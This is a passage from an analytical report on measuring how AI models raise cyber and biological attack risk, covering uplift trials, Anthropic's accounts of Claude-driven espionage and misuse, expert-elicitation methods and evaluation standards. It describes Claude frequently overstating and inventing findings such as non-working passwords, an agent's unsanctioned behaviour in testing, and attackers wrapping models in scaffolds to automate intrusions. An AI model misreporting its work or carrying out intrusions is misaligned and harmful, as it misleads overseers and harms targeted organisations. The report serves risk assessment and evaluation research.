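RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests they would be wide. If half the participants were novices, each of the four groups had about 39 people. If 30% of novices succeeded without AI and 48% with it, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be about 21 points either way. The true effect could then be slightly negative or more than twice as large as measured. The 13-point difference between the gains of novices and technical participants would have a margin of about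 30 points, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gained more.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither speedup was statistically significant. These ratios exclude everyone who failed, so they underestimate the time AI saved if it helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up.

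The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half the people with AI access had at least one request refused, and about a fifth needed three or more follow-up messages. Active Site had removed such filters for its biology trial. RAND's result therefore reflects the models as the public could use them, and an attacker with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

Neither group seems to have received guidance or tools from a specialist. The only difference between the groups that Aguirre and colleagues mention is access to AI, and a later RAND paper describes the participants as using the models as chatbots. The trial measured what people could get from a model by asking their own questions.

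### How skill and AI access combine

If novices really did gain more, AI narrowed the gap between skill levels, but results from a competition suggest that it can also widen the gap. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day capture-the-flag event that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. AI agents assisted 120 teams, while 958 teams had only people. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many challenges as elite teams without it, but less-skilled teams had weaker results.

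According to Hack The Box, 73.3% of the AI-assisted teams that attempted a challenge succeeded, compared with 46% of the others. Teams were not assigned at random to use AI, however. Teams able to connect an agent to a competition are probably more skilled to begin with, which could explain much of the difference.

The two findings are compatible. Many of RAND's technical participants may have been able to finish the easiest chain without AI, leaving AI little to add, while nearly everyone failed the harder ones. The competition had four levels of difficulty, so skilled teams had more room to improve. The teams also ran agents that could act on a computer, and a team member had to set those up.

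*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of another capture-the-flag event, found that experts wrote prompts with more technical detail and got better outcomes, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. This is one possible reason why expertise might increase the benefit of AI. The study doesn't show that an expert's prompt would work for a novice, because the experts were also better able to notice when the model had gone wrong.

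### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND's researchers later tried the trial's challenges themselves, using Claude Code. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved every challenge.

| | Trial | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Set-up | Chatbot | Claude Code |
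| Person in charge | Novice or technical participant | RAND researcher |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Less than an hour per challenge |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved them all |

Model access for the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their prompts and intervened only when a process got stuck. These tasks therefore did not require expert-written guidance, at least with a 2026 model in a general-purpose agent.

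RAND switched to newer models and to an agent at the same time, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would have helped to separate the two. This was a realistic option for attackers at the time, since the espionage group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 was already using Claude Code. If the older models had also solved the challenges in Claude Code, the trial's small effects would have come largely from giving people a chatbot instead of an agent.

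Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. This is plausible, but no novice took part in the later test. In one case, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. Nobody was defending the systems, a limitation that the researchers say future tests need to address.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

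In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

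The human operators had built a framework around Claude Code before the attacks began. It connected the model to security tools, most of them publicly available, and tracked each attack across stages. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding which data to take. In its shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions for each target.

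In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

These figures describe the running of the attacks. "Tactical work" doesn't naturally include designing and programming the framework, which probably took most of the operators' expertise. The operators also had to check Claude's output, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

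We don't know how much the framework added, because nobody ran the same model against the same targets without it. But a skilled group thought it worth building, and it worked well enough to get into several real organisations.

### Whether the system card underestimated the model

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, about two weeks after it detected the campaign. In the model's system card, which reports its test results, Anthropic wrote that feedback from red-teamers suggested the model "was unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Yet Anthropic later reported that an AI model had done most of the work in the campaign. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the group used, but the timing implies that it was older than Sonnet 4.5. The older models did worse on most of the system card's cyber tests.

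The two statements are about different things, so they aren't clear evidence of underestimation. The red-teamers were judging a model's ability to run an operation mostly by itself, while the 80% to 90% figure is the model's share of the work in an operation that people set up and supervised. A small human share can determine whether an operation succeeds. If an attack depends on five decisions and a model working alone gets each one right 70% of the time, its chance of getting all five right is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A person who checks those five decisions could raise the success rate several times over while doing very little of the work.

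The group relied on standard tools and put its programming effort into connecting them rather than developing new ways to attack, so a red-teamer could reasonably call such an operation effective but not "advanced".

The attackers also needed less reliability than a test requires. If a "handful" means five, they succeeded against about one in six of their 30 targets, and they could move on whenever an attack failed. In a test, a model that fails five attempts on one network scores zero for that network.

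The tests gave the model a much plainer set-up, with a code editor, a command line, standard security tools and basic instructions about its goal. The model failed on five of the Incalmo networks without the toolkit, and Anthropic treated this as evidence of "a critical gap" in its ability to run attacks from start to finish. That fairly describes the model in a plain set-up, but the result was a poor guide to what the model could help a group with its own framework do.

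Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that better scaffolds, larger token budgets and repeated attempts might already bring out considerable performance that its tests had missed. It also noted that a sophisticated group such as a state agency might benefit even if the model handled only a small part of an attack. Testing whether the model can work "mostly autonomously" is therefore the wrong way to assess the risk from such a group.

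In the card, Anthropic formally judged that the model could not substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyber events, and a handful of espionage intrusions does not contradict that. But attackers could already automate most of an intrusion before the card came out, so anyone who took the red-teamers' remark to mean they couldn't would have been wrong.

The disagreement over autonomy continued into the next year. According to TechInformed, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* focused on AI's unreliability over long tasks. The Zero Energy results show that this obstacle has since become much smaller.

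### Who built the tools in later attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators obtained their scaffolds in different ways.

A suspected Russian state group wrote custom workflows that automated much of an operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Some of these workflows ran on an expert's written procedures, stored as skill files, the format used in SkillsBench. In one part of the operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to revise those files.

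A single French-speaking political activist used a publicly available attack framework, along with tools they had built with Claude's help, to break into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics. So attackers do use scaffolds that other people have published. But this attacker, who also built a custom scanner and a large searchable database of stolen records, was hardly a beginner.

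Anthropic describes the trend by saying that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The cases support part of that claim. They show individuals doing work that would once have taken a team, but not what those individuals could have done without AI. Some also had relevant training. One Chinese-speaking group included two computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company.

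People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic adds that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. More automation let attackers work faster and against more targets, but it did not by itself determine how much harm they did.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year and scored each one's risk from 0 to 100. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign scored 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many attack techniques as its 30. The researchers attribute the difference to the group's scaffold. Across all the accounts, attackers' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation.

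This finding partly reflects how the score works. One of its three components is the model's contribution to the harm, so attackers whose scaffolds let the model do most of the work tend to score highly. The argument about scaffolds also relies heavily on one group. In the full set of accounts, the best marker of high risk was asking the model for help spreading through a network after a break-in. Guru and colleagues forecast that scaffolds will become the main distinguishing feature as more attackers learn to use AI for such work.

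Government sources add little independent evidence so far. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, lists a February 2026 attack in which a low-skilled person used several commercial AI services to break into poorly protected devices. It also lists a June case in which attackers used AI to build their own system for testing malicious software, so the model helped create the tools around it. Both summaries come from industry reporting.

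### What case reports leave out

A developer can report only the attacks it detects on its own service. Anthropic sees how people use Claude, but not what they do with competitors' products or with models they run on their own computers. Attackers who value secrecy have a good reason to run models locally.

Heavily automated attacks may also be easier to detect. At its peak, the espionage framework sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far more conspicuous than a skilled person's occasional question. Published cases could therefore exaggerate how much attackers depend on elaborate scaffolds. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that improved detection, rather than a change in behaviour, may explain some of the rise.

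The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on failures. Reports sometimes give the number of targets an attacker tried, as with the activist's 14 out of 42, but these figures cover only operations notable enough to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". Nobody has counted the people who built a scaffold, failed and gave up, so the success rate per target in published cases can't be used to estimate how often such scaffolds work.

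The company that made the model is often the one reporting an attack. It can benefit from a dramatic account, which makes its product look powerful and its security team effective, or from a modest one, which makes the product look safe. Outsiders can rarely check the logs. The day after publishing its account of the espionage campaign, Anthropic corrected a claim that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second. Other organisations sometimes publish incidents too, including the UK AI Security Institute, which reported on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing. But GAO found that experts still regard insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and without shared records researchers can't compare attackers who had a specialist's scaffold with those who didn't.

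## Experts' estimates of the step from capability to risk

The risk from a model depends on how many people would use it to attack, how often they would succeed, and how much harm they would do. A model may be able to break into a company's network without anyone wanting to use it that way, and a successful attack may do little damage. Even a perfect capability evaluation would not measure most of these quantities, so researchers ask experts to estimate them in order to turn a score into an estimate of harm.

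The simplest calculation multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used a longer version to estimate the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In one scenario, AI helps an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than specialists.

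Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but Righetti's analysis, which they were reviewing, may have influenced their figures.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. Each expert first answers alone. The organisers then share the group's estimates and reasons without names, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or to change one's mind.

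Studies of AI risk often use a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts talk to one another between two private rounds of estimates. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The organisers then combine the second-round answers, often giving every expert equal weight.

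### Weighting experts by performance

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, called "seed questions". The organisers know the answers to these, but the experts don't. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions were about future ones.

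*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams and Wilson, 2020) explains the two scores behind the weights. The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall inside an expert's ranges as often as she says they will. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could always be right by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if she performs below a cut-off the organisers choose.

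In a simplified, invented example, three experts each give 90% ranges for ten seed questions, so about nine of each expert's ranges should contain the true answer. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, miss that target by at least as much as this expert did. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Answers inside range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimated chance that an attack succeeds |
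|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 66% | 10% |
| B | 8 of 10 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 34% | 20% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0% | 60% |

The simple average of the three estimates is 30%, and the weighted average is about 13%. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but too few of the true answers fell inside them, so her estimate got no weight. Because there were only ten seed questions, one more true answer inside her ranges would have raised her calibration score to 0.08, above the cut-off, and the weighted average to about 19%.

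*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found a milder effect when it used Cooke's weights to combine answers from several AI models. Accuracy rose from 85.9% with five seed questions per subject to 87.4% with fifty. With five, a simpler method that gave each model one overall weight did slightly better.

The best-known validation results favour Cooke's model. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, and beat both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the comparison scored the combined estimates with the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights, so it was not an independent test of them. Williams and Wilson cite other studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly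 worse.

Cooke's model is hard to apply to AI risk because good seed questions are scarce. An expert may be well calibrated about past ransomware payments but not about what criminals will do with an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Seed questions can also overlap, so one misunderstanding can lead an expert to get several answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this overlap.

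### Nine models of cyber risk

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each model uses the four factors above and measures harm in dollars. The chance of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to complete every step:

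chance of success = chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × …

Each step's chance of success assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chances are multiplied together and small improvements compound quickly. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 80% to 90%, the chance of completing them all rises from 33% to 59%.

The researchers first used past incidents to estimate the risk without AI and had specialists check the figures. As a test, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person.

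Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part in a two-round IDEA study to estimate what AI adds. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion between rounds. Each risk model required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine worked on only one, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

The experts considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, they assumed it was the hardest task an AI model could solve, then estimated, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with this model could complete a given step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. It also encouraged experts to infer the model's broader abilities instead of considering only the skills that the task required.

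Murray and colleagues then placed real AI models on the scale formed by these answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. They counted the untested tasks as failures and assumed that the model could solve the 20 easiest of the 42 tasks in the online collection. The hardest of those 20 had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes. But the experts had considered only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest of these within the 45-minute limit was the eleventh easiest in the collection, with a fastest time of 11 minutes. The estimate for "state-of-the-art" AI was therefore based on a much weaker performance on Cybench than the published score.

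The second benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that its leaderboard was out of date and probably led them to underestimate current AI. Newer models have since solved all of Cybench, so the estimates for its hardest tasks are now the relevant ones.

### How far the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some of this difference is to be expected, since probabilities, unlike these quantities, have a fixed upper limit.

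The discussion between rounds revealed some of the reasons. Some experts thought AI would let new groups enter the ransomware business, while others said the main barrier was getting established criminals to accept them. They also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. A benchmark score can't settle either question. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which discusses these methods, adds that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from their answering different questions.

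Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average did not always give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline. The study did not weight the experts by performance, so these answers counted as much as the others.

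### Simulated experts

For the other eight risk models, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware risk model, where they compared it with the human experts, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

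The simulated experts also agreed with one another more, perhaps because one AI model played all five. They sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though that model could also solve the easier ones. The human experts mostly avoided this mistake, but seeing all the tasks together may have prompted them to give steadily rising answers.

Seven of the nine risk models showed an increase in risk from state-of-the-art AI, and the other two showed a decrease. The researchers attribute the decrease partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so left out rare, very costly attacks. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Closer agreement with the human experts would not have proved the simulated experts right, because nobody knows the true values.

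### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 virologists helped develop it.

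Most participants expected AI to reach that level between 2030 and 2040. The institute and SecureBio then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Most participants were therefore late by about five years or more in forecasting a capability that researchers could measure almost immediately.

We shouldn't simply replace 0.3% with 1.5%, because participants who thought the test was very difficult may have imagined that only a far more capable model could pass it. Once they learned that an existing model could, they might reasonably have concluded that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

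A later survey found an error in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial with novices. The median predictions for the share who would complete all three central tasks were:

| | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
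| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate estimates, although there were only 17 of them. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, which fits the earlier finding that experts are poor judges of how long beginners need.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' estimates also converged after they saw the results and one another's predictions, but this agreement is useful only if the evidence that produced it is a good guide to the risk.

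### What a low score does to the estimate

If experts receive a score from a baseline scaffold, their estimates will be too low for any attacker with a better one, unless they correct for the difference. The error can also grow, because a more capable model may affect several factors at once. Suppose that experts give these invented estimates for the same AI model:

| | Based on a plain set-up | Based on expert-written scaffolding |
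|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks each year | 50 | 115 |

None of the individual factors rises by more than 60%, but the number of successful attacks more than doubles. If only a few groups could get the better scaffold, the number of successful attacks would still rise, but by less. Experts would also need to estimate how many groups have the scaffold, which adds another uncertain factor.

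Murray and colleagues asked the experts to consider a model's broader abilities and to assume that attackers can get past its safeguards, but not to correct for the elicitation gap by estimating how much better the model would do with a specialist's tools. The experts could not have fully corrected the result anyway, because they estimated the risk from hypothetical models, and the researchers placed real ones on the scale using published scores. A score from a weak scaffold would put a real model too low on the scale even if every expert's answer was right.

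The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of its biological risk survey don't mention asking for a correction either. The Virology Capabilities Test needs much less scaffolding than an agent task, so the gap there may be small. The problem is more serious for Parry and colleagues' survey, because the novices in the trial had no specialist's guidance. Forecasters who lowered their risk estimates may have treated the trial as evidence about better-prepared people too. Parry and colleagues also asked about future trials with different AI models but the same design, so nobody estimated what expert guidance would add.

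Some experts may correct for a weak scaffold without being asked, and by different amounts. Their disagreement about scaffolds would then look like disagreement about risk. If the evaluators had already raised the score to allow for better elicitation, these experts would be repeating the correction. They might not report it in their written reasons, since experts often describe their own reasoning poorly.

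## What evaluators report, and when a scaffolded score can bound risk

Forecasters can correct for a weak scaffold only if they know what it contained, how long specialists worked on it, how many tokens each attempt could use, and why the team stopped trying to improve the result. Governments and testing institutes have begun to write rules for elicitation experiments, but these are much more specific about how to run the experiments than about how much effort is enough.

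### AISI's checklist

In July 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a summary of the checklist its teams follow in elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They also look for egregious failures to fix, check that the model is using its tools appropriately, and try different prompting techniques. The baseline matters because a poor one exaggerates the new scaffold's benefit. Project Naptime's twentyfold gain, for example, came partly from a comparison with a test that had stopped models from reasoning.

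The checklist also covers data leakage, which occurs when information about the final test tasks influences the development work. Expert-written guidance is prone to this, because a specialist who has read the tasks can write advice that fits them and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a safeguard that it credits to AISI. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to divide their tasks into three groups that don't overlap:

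- two to five tasks for exploring how the model behaves
- 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

This is hard with the small task sets common in dangerous-capability testing. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the split would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. If a model solved five out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Evaluators can't divide a single large cyber range such as Zero Energy this way. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and leaves the special problems of testing agents, including scaffold design, to other documents.

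AISI's researchers report failed experiments to one another as well as successful ones, so that nobody repeats the work. Outside readers also need to know about the failures, because the best of many scaffolds can score well by chance. Suppose a team tries 20 scaffolds, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each of them and with the baseline. On a test of 25 tasks, the best of the 20 would score about 69% by chance alone. If the team published only this score, its scaffold would seem to have added 19 points. On a fresh set of tasks, the same scaffold would probably score closer to 50%. The Network also asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final ones.

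AISI also uses elicitation experiments to estimate what different attackers could do. Attackers with technical skill don't always have knowledge of the field or computing resources, and vice versa. A virologist may know what advice to give but be unable to program an agent, while a criminal group may have good programmers but no biologist. A single test that includes every kind of help would overestimate what either could do, so evaluators need a separate set-up for each kind of attacker they are worried about.

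AISI has a checklist for full elicitation experiments, but it does not always build a dedicated scaffold, so readers can't assume that a score came from such an experiment. AISI also considers the norms for the more intuitive and creative parts of elicitation to be still developing, and those parts probably include turning a specialist's know-how into guidance.

### What the European code asks for

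The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, released in July 2025 as part of a code of practice, sets a standard of effort. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the chapter to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide.

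Developers who sign the code agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model, and use scaffolds and tools like those that customers will probably have. Their evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the field. Members can show either by having a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years. These qualifications don't show whether someone can explain what they know, and the code doesn't require developers to interview specialists or have them write guidance.

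Neither the code nor the Network's guidance requires a full account of the effort behind a score:

| | Code from the European Commission | Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Describe how the team elicited the model's performance | Record the settings tried, discarded and kept; scaffold design is out of scope |
| Experts' time | Describe the team's resources, including time and staff | No request for hours |
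| Token budget | Describe the team's computing budget | Report reasoning effort and the number of attempts |
| When to stop | At least match the relevant misusers; 20 working days or more suits most tests | No rule for ending the tuning |

A developer could apparently satisfy the code by reporting that an adequate team worked for 20 days, without saying how much of that time a specialist spent on the scaffold.

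The code also asks for at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These go to the EU's AI Office, which can use them to spot failures that the set-up caused. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled run, though the office can ask for more samples.

Company documents have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's standard is the effort of a motivated bad actor, but it doesn't specify how much effort that is. Anthropic warns that its cyber tests may have underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a forecaster can't turn that warning into a number. AISI's account of its two-week scaffold experiment is more useful because it gives both the effort and the result.

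*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's methods, explains that a pass rate alone doesn't reveal whether more engineering would raise it, or by how much. Evaluators could show this by publishing the score after each week of work. Gains of 6, 3 and 1 points in successive weeks would suggest that the team was close to the highest score it could reach. The model might be capable of more, though, since a specialist with different knowledge could raise the score further.

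### When the evaluators' effort bounds the risk

The essay from Redwood Research sets out when a low score should be reassuring. It defines a capability evaluation as a test that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model will be in a particular setting. This upper bound applies only to a specified group of people using a fixed model in fixed conditions, so it is compatible with the point that a low score is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

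In what Redwood calls human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the attackers and tries to get dangerous performance out of the model. If the team has at least as much labour and skill as the attackers and still fails, the attackers will probably fail too. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists and be more skilled.

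Evaluators have to compare the red team with all attackers combined, because many weak attackers together can be more likely to succeed than one strong team. Suppose the red team has a 50% chance of finding a set-up that makes the model dangerous, and each of 100 independent attackers has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one attacker finds it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Evaluators therefore need to know roughly how many attackers there are, which was among the quantities experts disagreed about most in the study of ransomware risk.

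### Know-how that stays with the expert

Redwood's comparison counts all of the evaluators' skill, but the model benefits only from the part that reaches it. If specialists write guidance and then leave the model to work alone, they may leave out much of what they know, just as the surgeons left their decisions out of their teaching. An attacker who supervises the model can notice and correct a mistake without having stated the rule it breaks. The operator in the suspected Russian campaign, for instance, revised the written procedures during the operation. A team of excellent specialists could therefore get less out of a model than somewhat weaker attackers who watch it closely. Evaluators can narrow this gap by having the specialists work with the model directly instead of handing over a document.

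Know-how that the evaluators lack matters less when the attackers are unskilled, because the attackers lack it too. Lone-wolf terrorists are therefore a favourable example for Redwood's argument. The risk from state groups is much harder to bound, since they may have as many specialists as the evaluators and can spend far longer than 20 working days on a single framework.

### Tools that improve after release

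Redwood Research acknowledges that no red team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", which may produce much better scaffolds after the test. It proposes that developers forecast improvements and repeat the evaluation periodically with the latest methods, treating conditions as fixed between tests. The red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so it should be able to keep up.

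That works only for published methods, because the red team can't see the advantage a group gains from a framework it builds in private. Repeating the test also helps only if the developer can act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it, but people who have downloaded a model can keep using it with every new scaffold. For downloadable models, the original test would have to cover tools that don't exist yet.

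The European Commission's code requires developers to update their report if they have reason to think their safety argument no longer holds, for example because the model has access to additional tools or more computing power. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. A powerful new public toolkit might trigger an update, but only if the developer notices it and decides that it matters.

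### Crediting the model with the tool's work

An upper bound can also be too high to be useful. If evaluators give a model a toolkit that no relevant attacker could obtain, a high score doesn't show that those attackers are dangerous. The code allows such toolkits because it sets only a minimum for elicitation. Overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it, but a developer might then restrict a useful model without preventing any attacks.

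Even if attackers can get the toolkit, the score doesn't show how much a new model adds, since a toolkit like Incalmo can make older models effective too. To judge the effect of a release, developers need to compare the new model with the best one attackers already have, using the same toolkit for both. If the new model succeeds 80% of the time and the existing one 75%, the release adds five percentage points, but a report that gave only the 80% would look alarming.

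### Claims that fit the measurement

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist writing with CSET, suggests asking of any evaluation what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Batalis gives the example of a model that finds errors researchers added to published laboratory protocols. Finding these errors isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed. The two skills may overlap, but the added error is in the text, while the person in the laboratory may not have written down what went wrong.

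The same questions help with negative results. A failed test doesn't show that a model could never do a task. It can support a narrower claim, such as that three specialists worked on the scaffold for 20 days and the model still failed all 30 test tasks, with 50 million tokens for each attempt. A reader can compare that effort with what a particular attacker could manage. Even so, 30 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

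*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that evaluators can make statistical predictions from test results about other tasks from the same set, but that it isn't clear how well a capability carries over to another context. Redwood treats applying results to another context as a separate step, so a team that has matched the attackers' effort on the test tasks still has to argue that those tasks resemble an attack.

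*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation requires evaluators to state their assumptions. For a scaffolded score, these include who the attackers are and what tools they can get. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends sharing enough for people to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For a dangerous capability, these aims can conflict, because the details that let readers check a result may also help an attacker.

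### Money and secrecy

Thorough elicitation takes specialists' time and many long runs. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, a tool that reduces the cost of the runs by continuing tests where results are uncertain and stopping them where results are precise or stable enough. Evaluators can use it to decide when to stop repeating a test, but not when to stop improving the scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritise, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

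Publishing a strong scaffold lets other researchers check the result, but it also gives attackers a tool. At least one attacker that Anthropic caught had relied on a publicly available attack framework. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes a compromise in which developers may keep a scaffold private if they show that it is effective, which they could do by running the same model in the strongest relevant open-source scaffold or by comparing results on a public benchmark such as SWE-bench. This is a reasonable check on general-purpose scaffolding, but it wouldn't reveal missing specialist knowledge, because an agent can be excellent at fixing software without any of a virologist's know-how.

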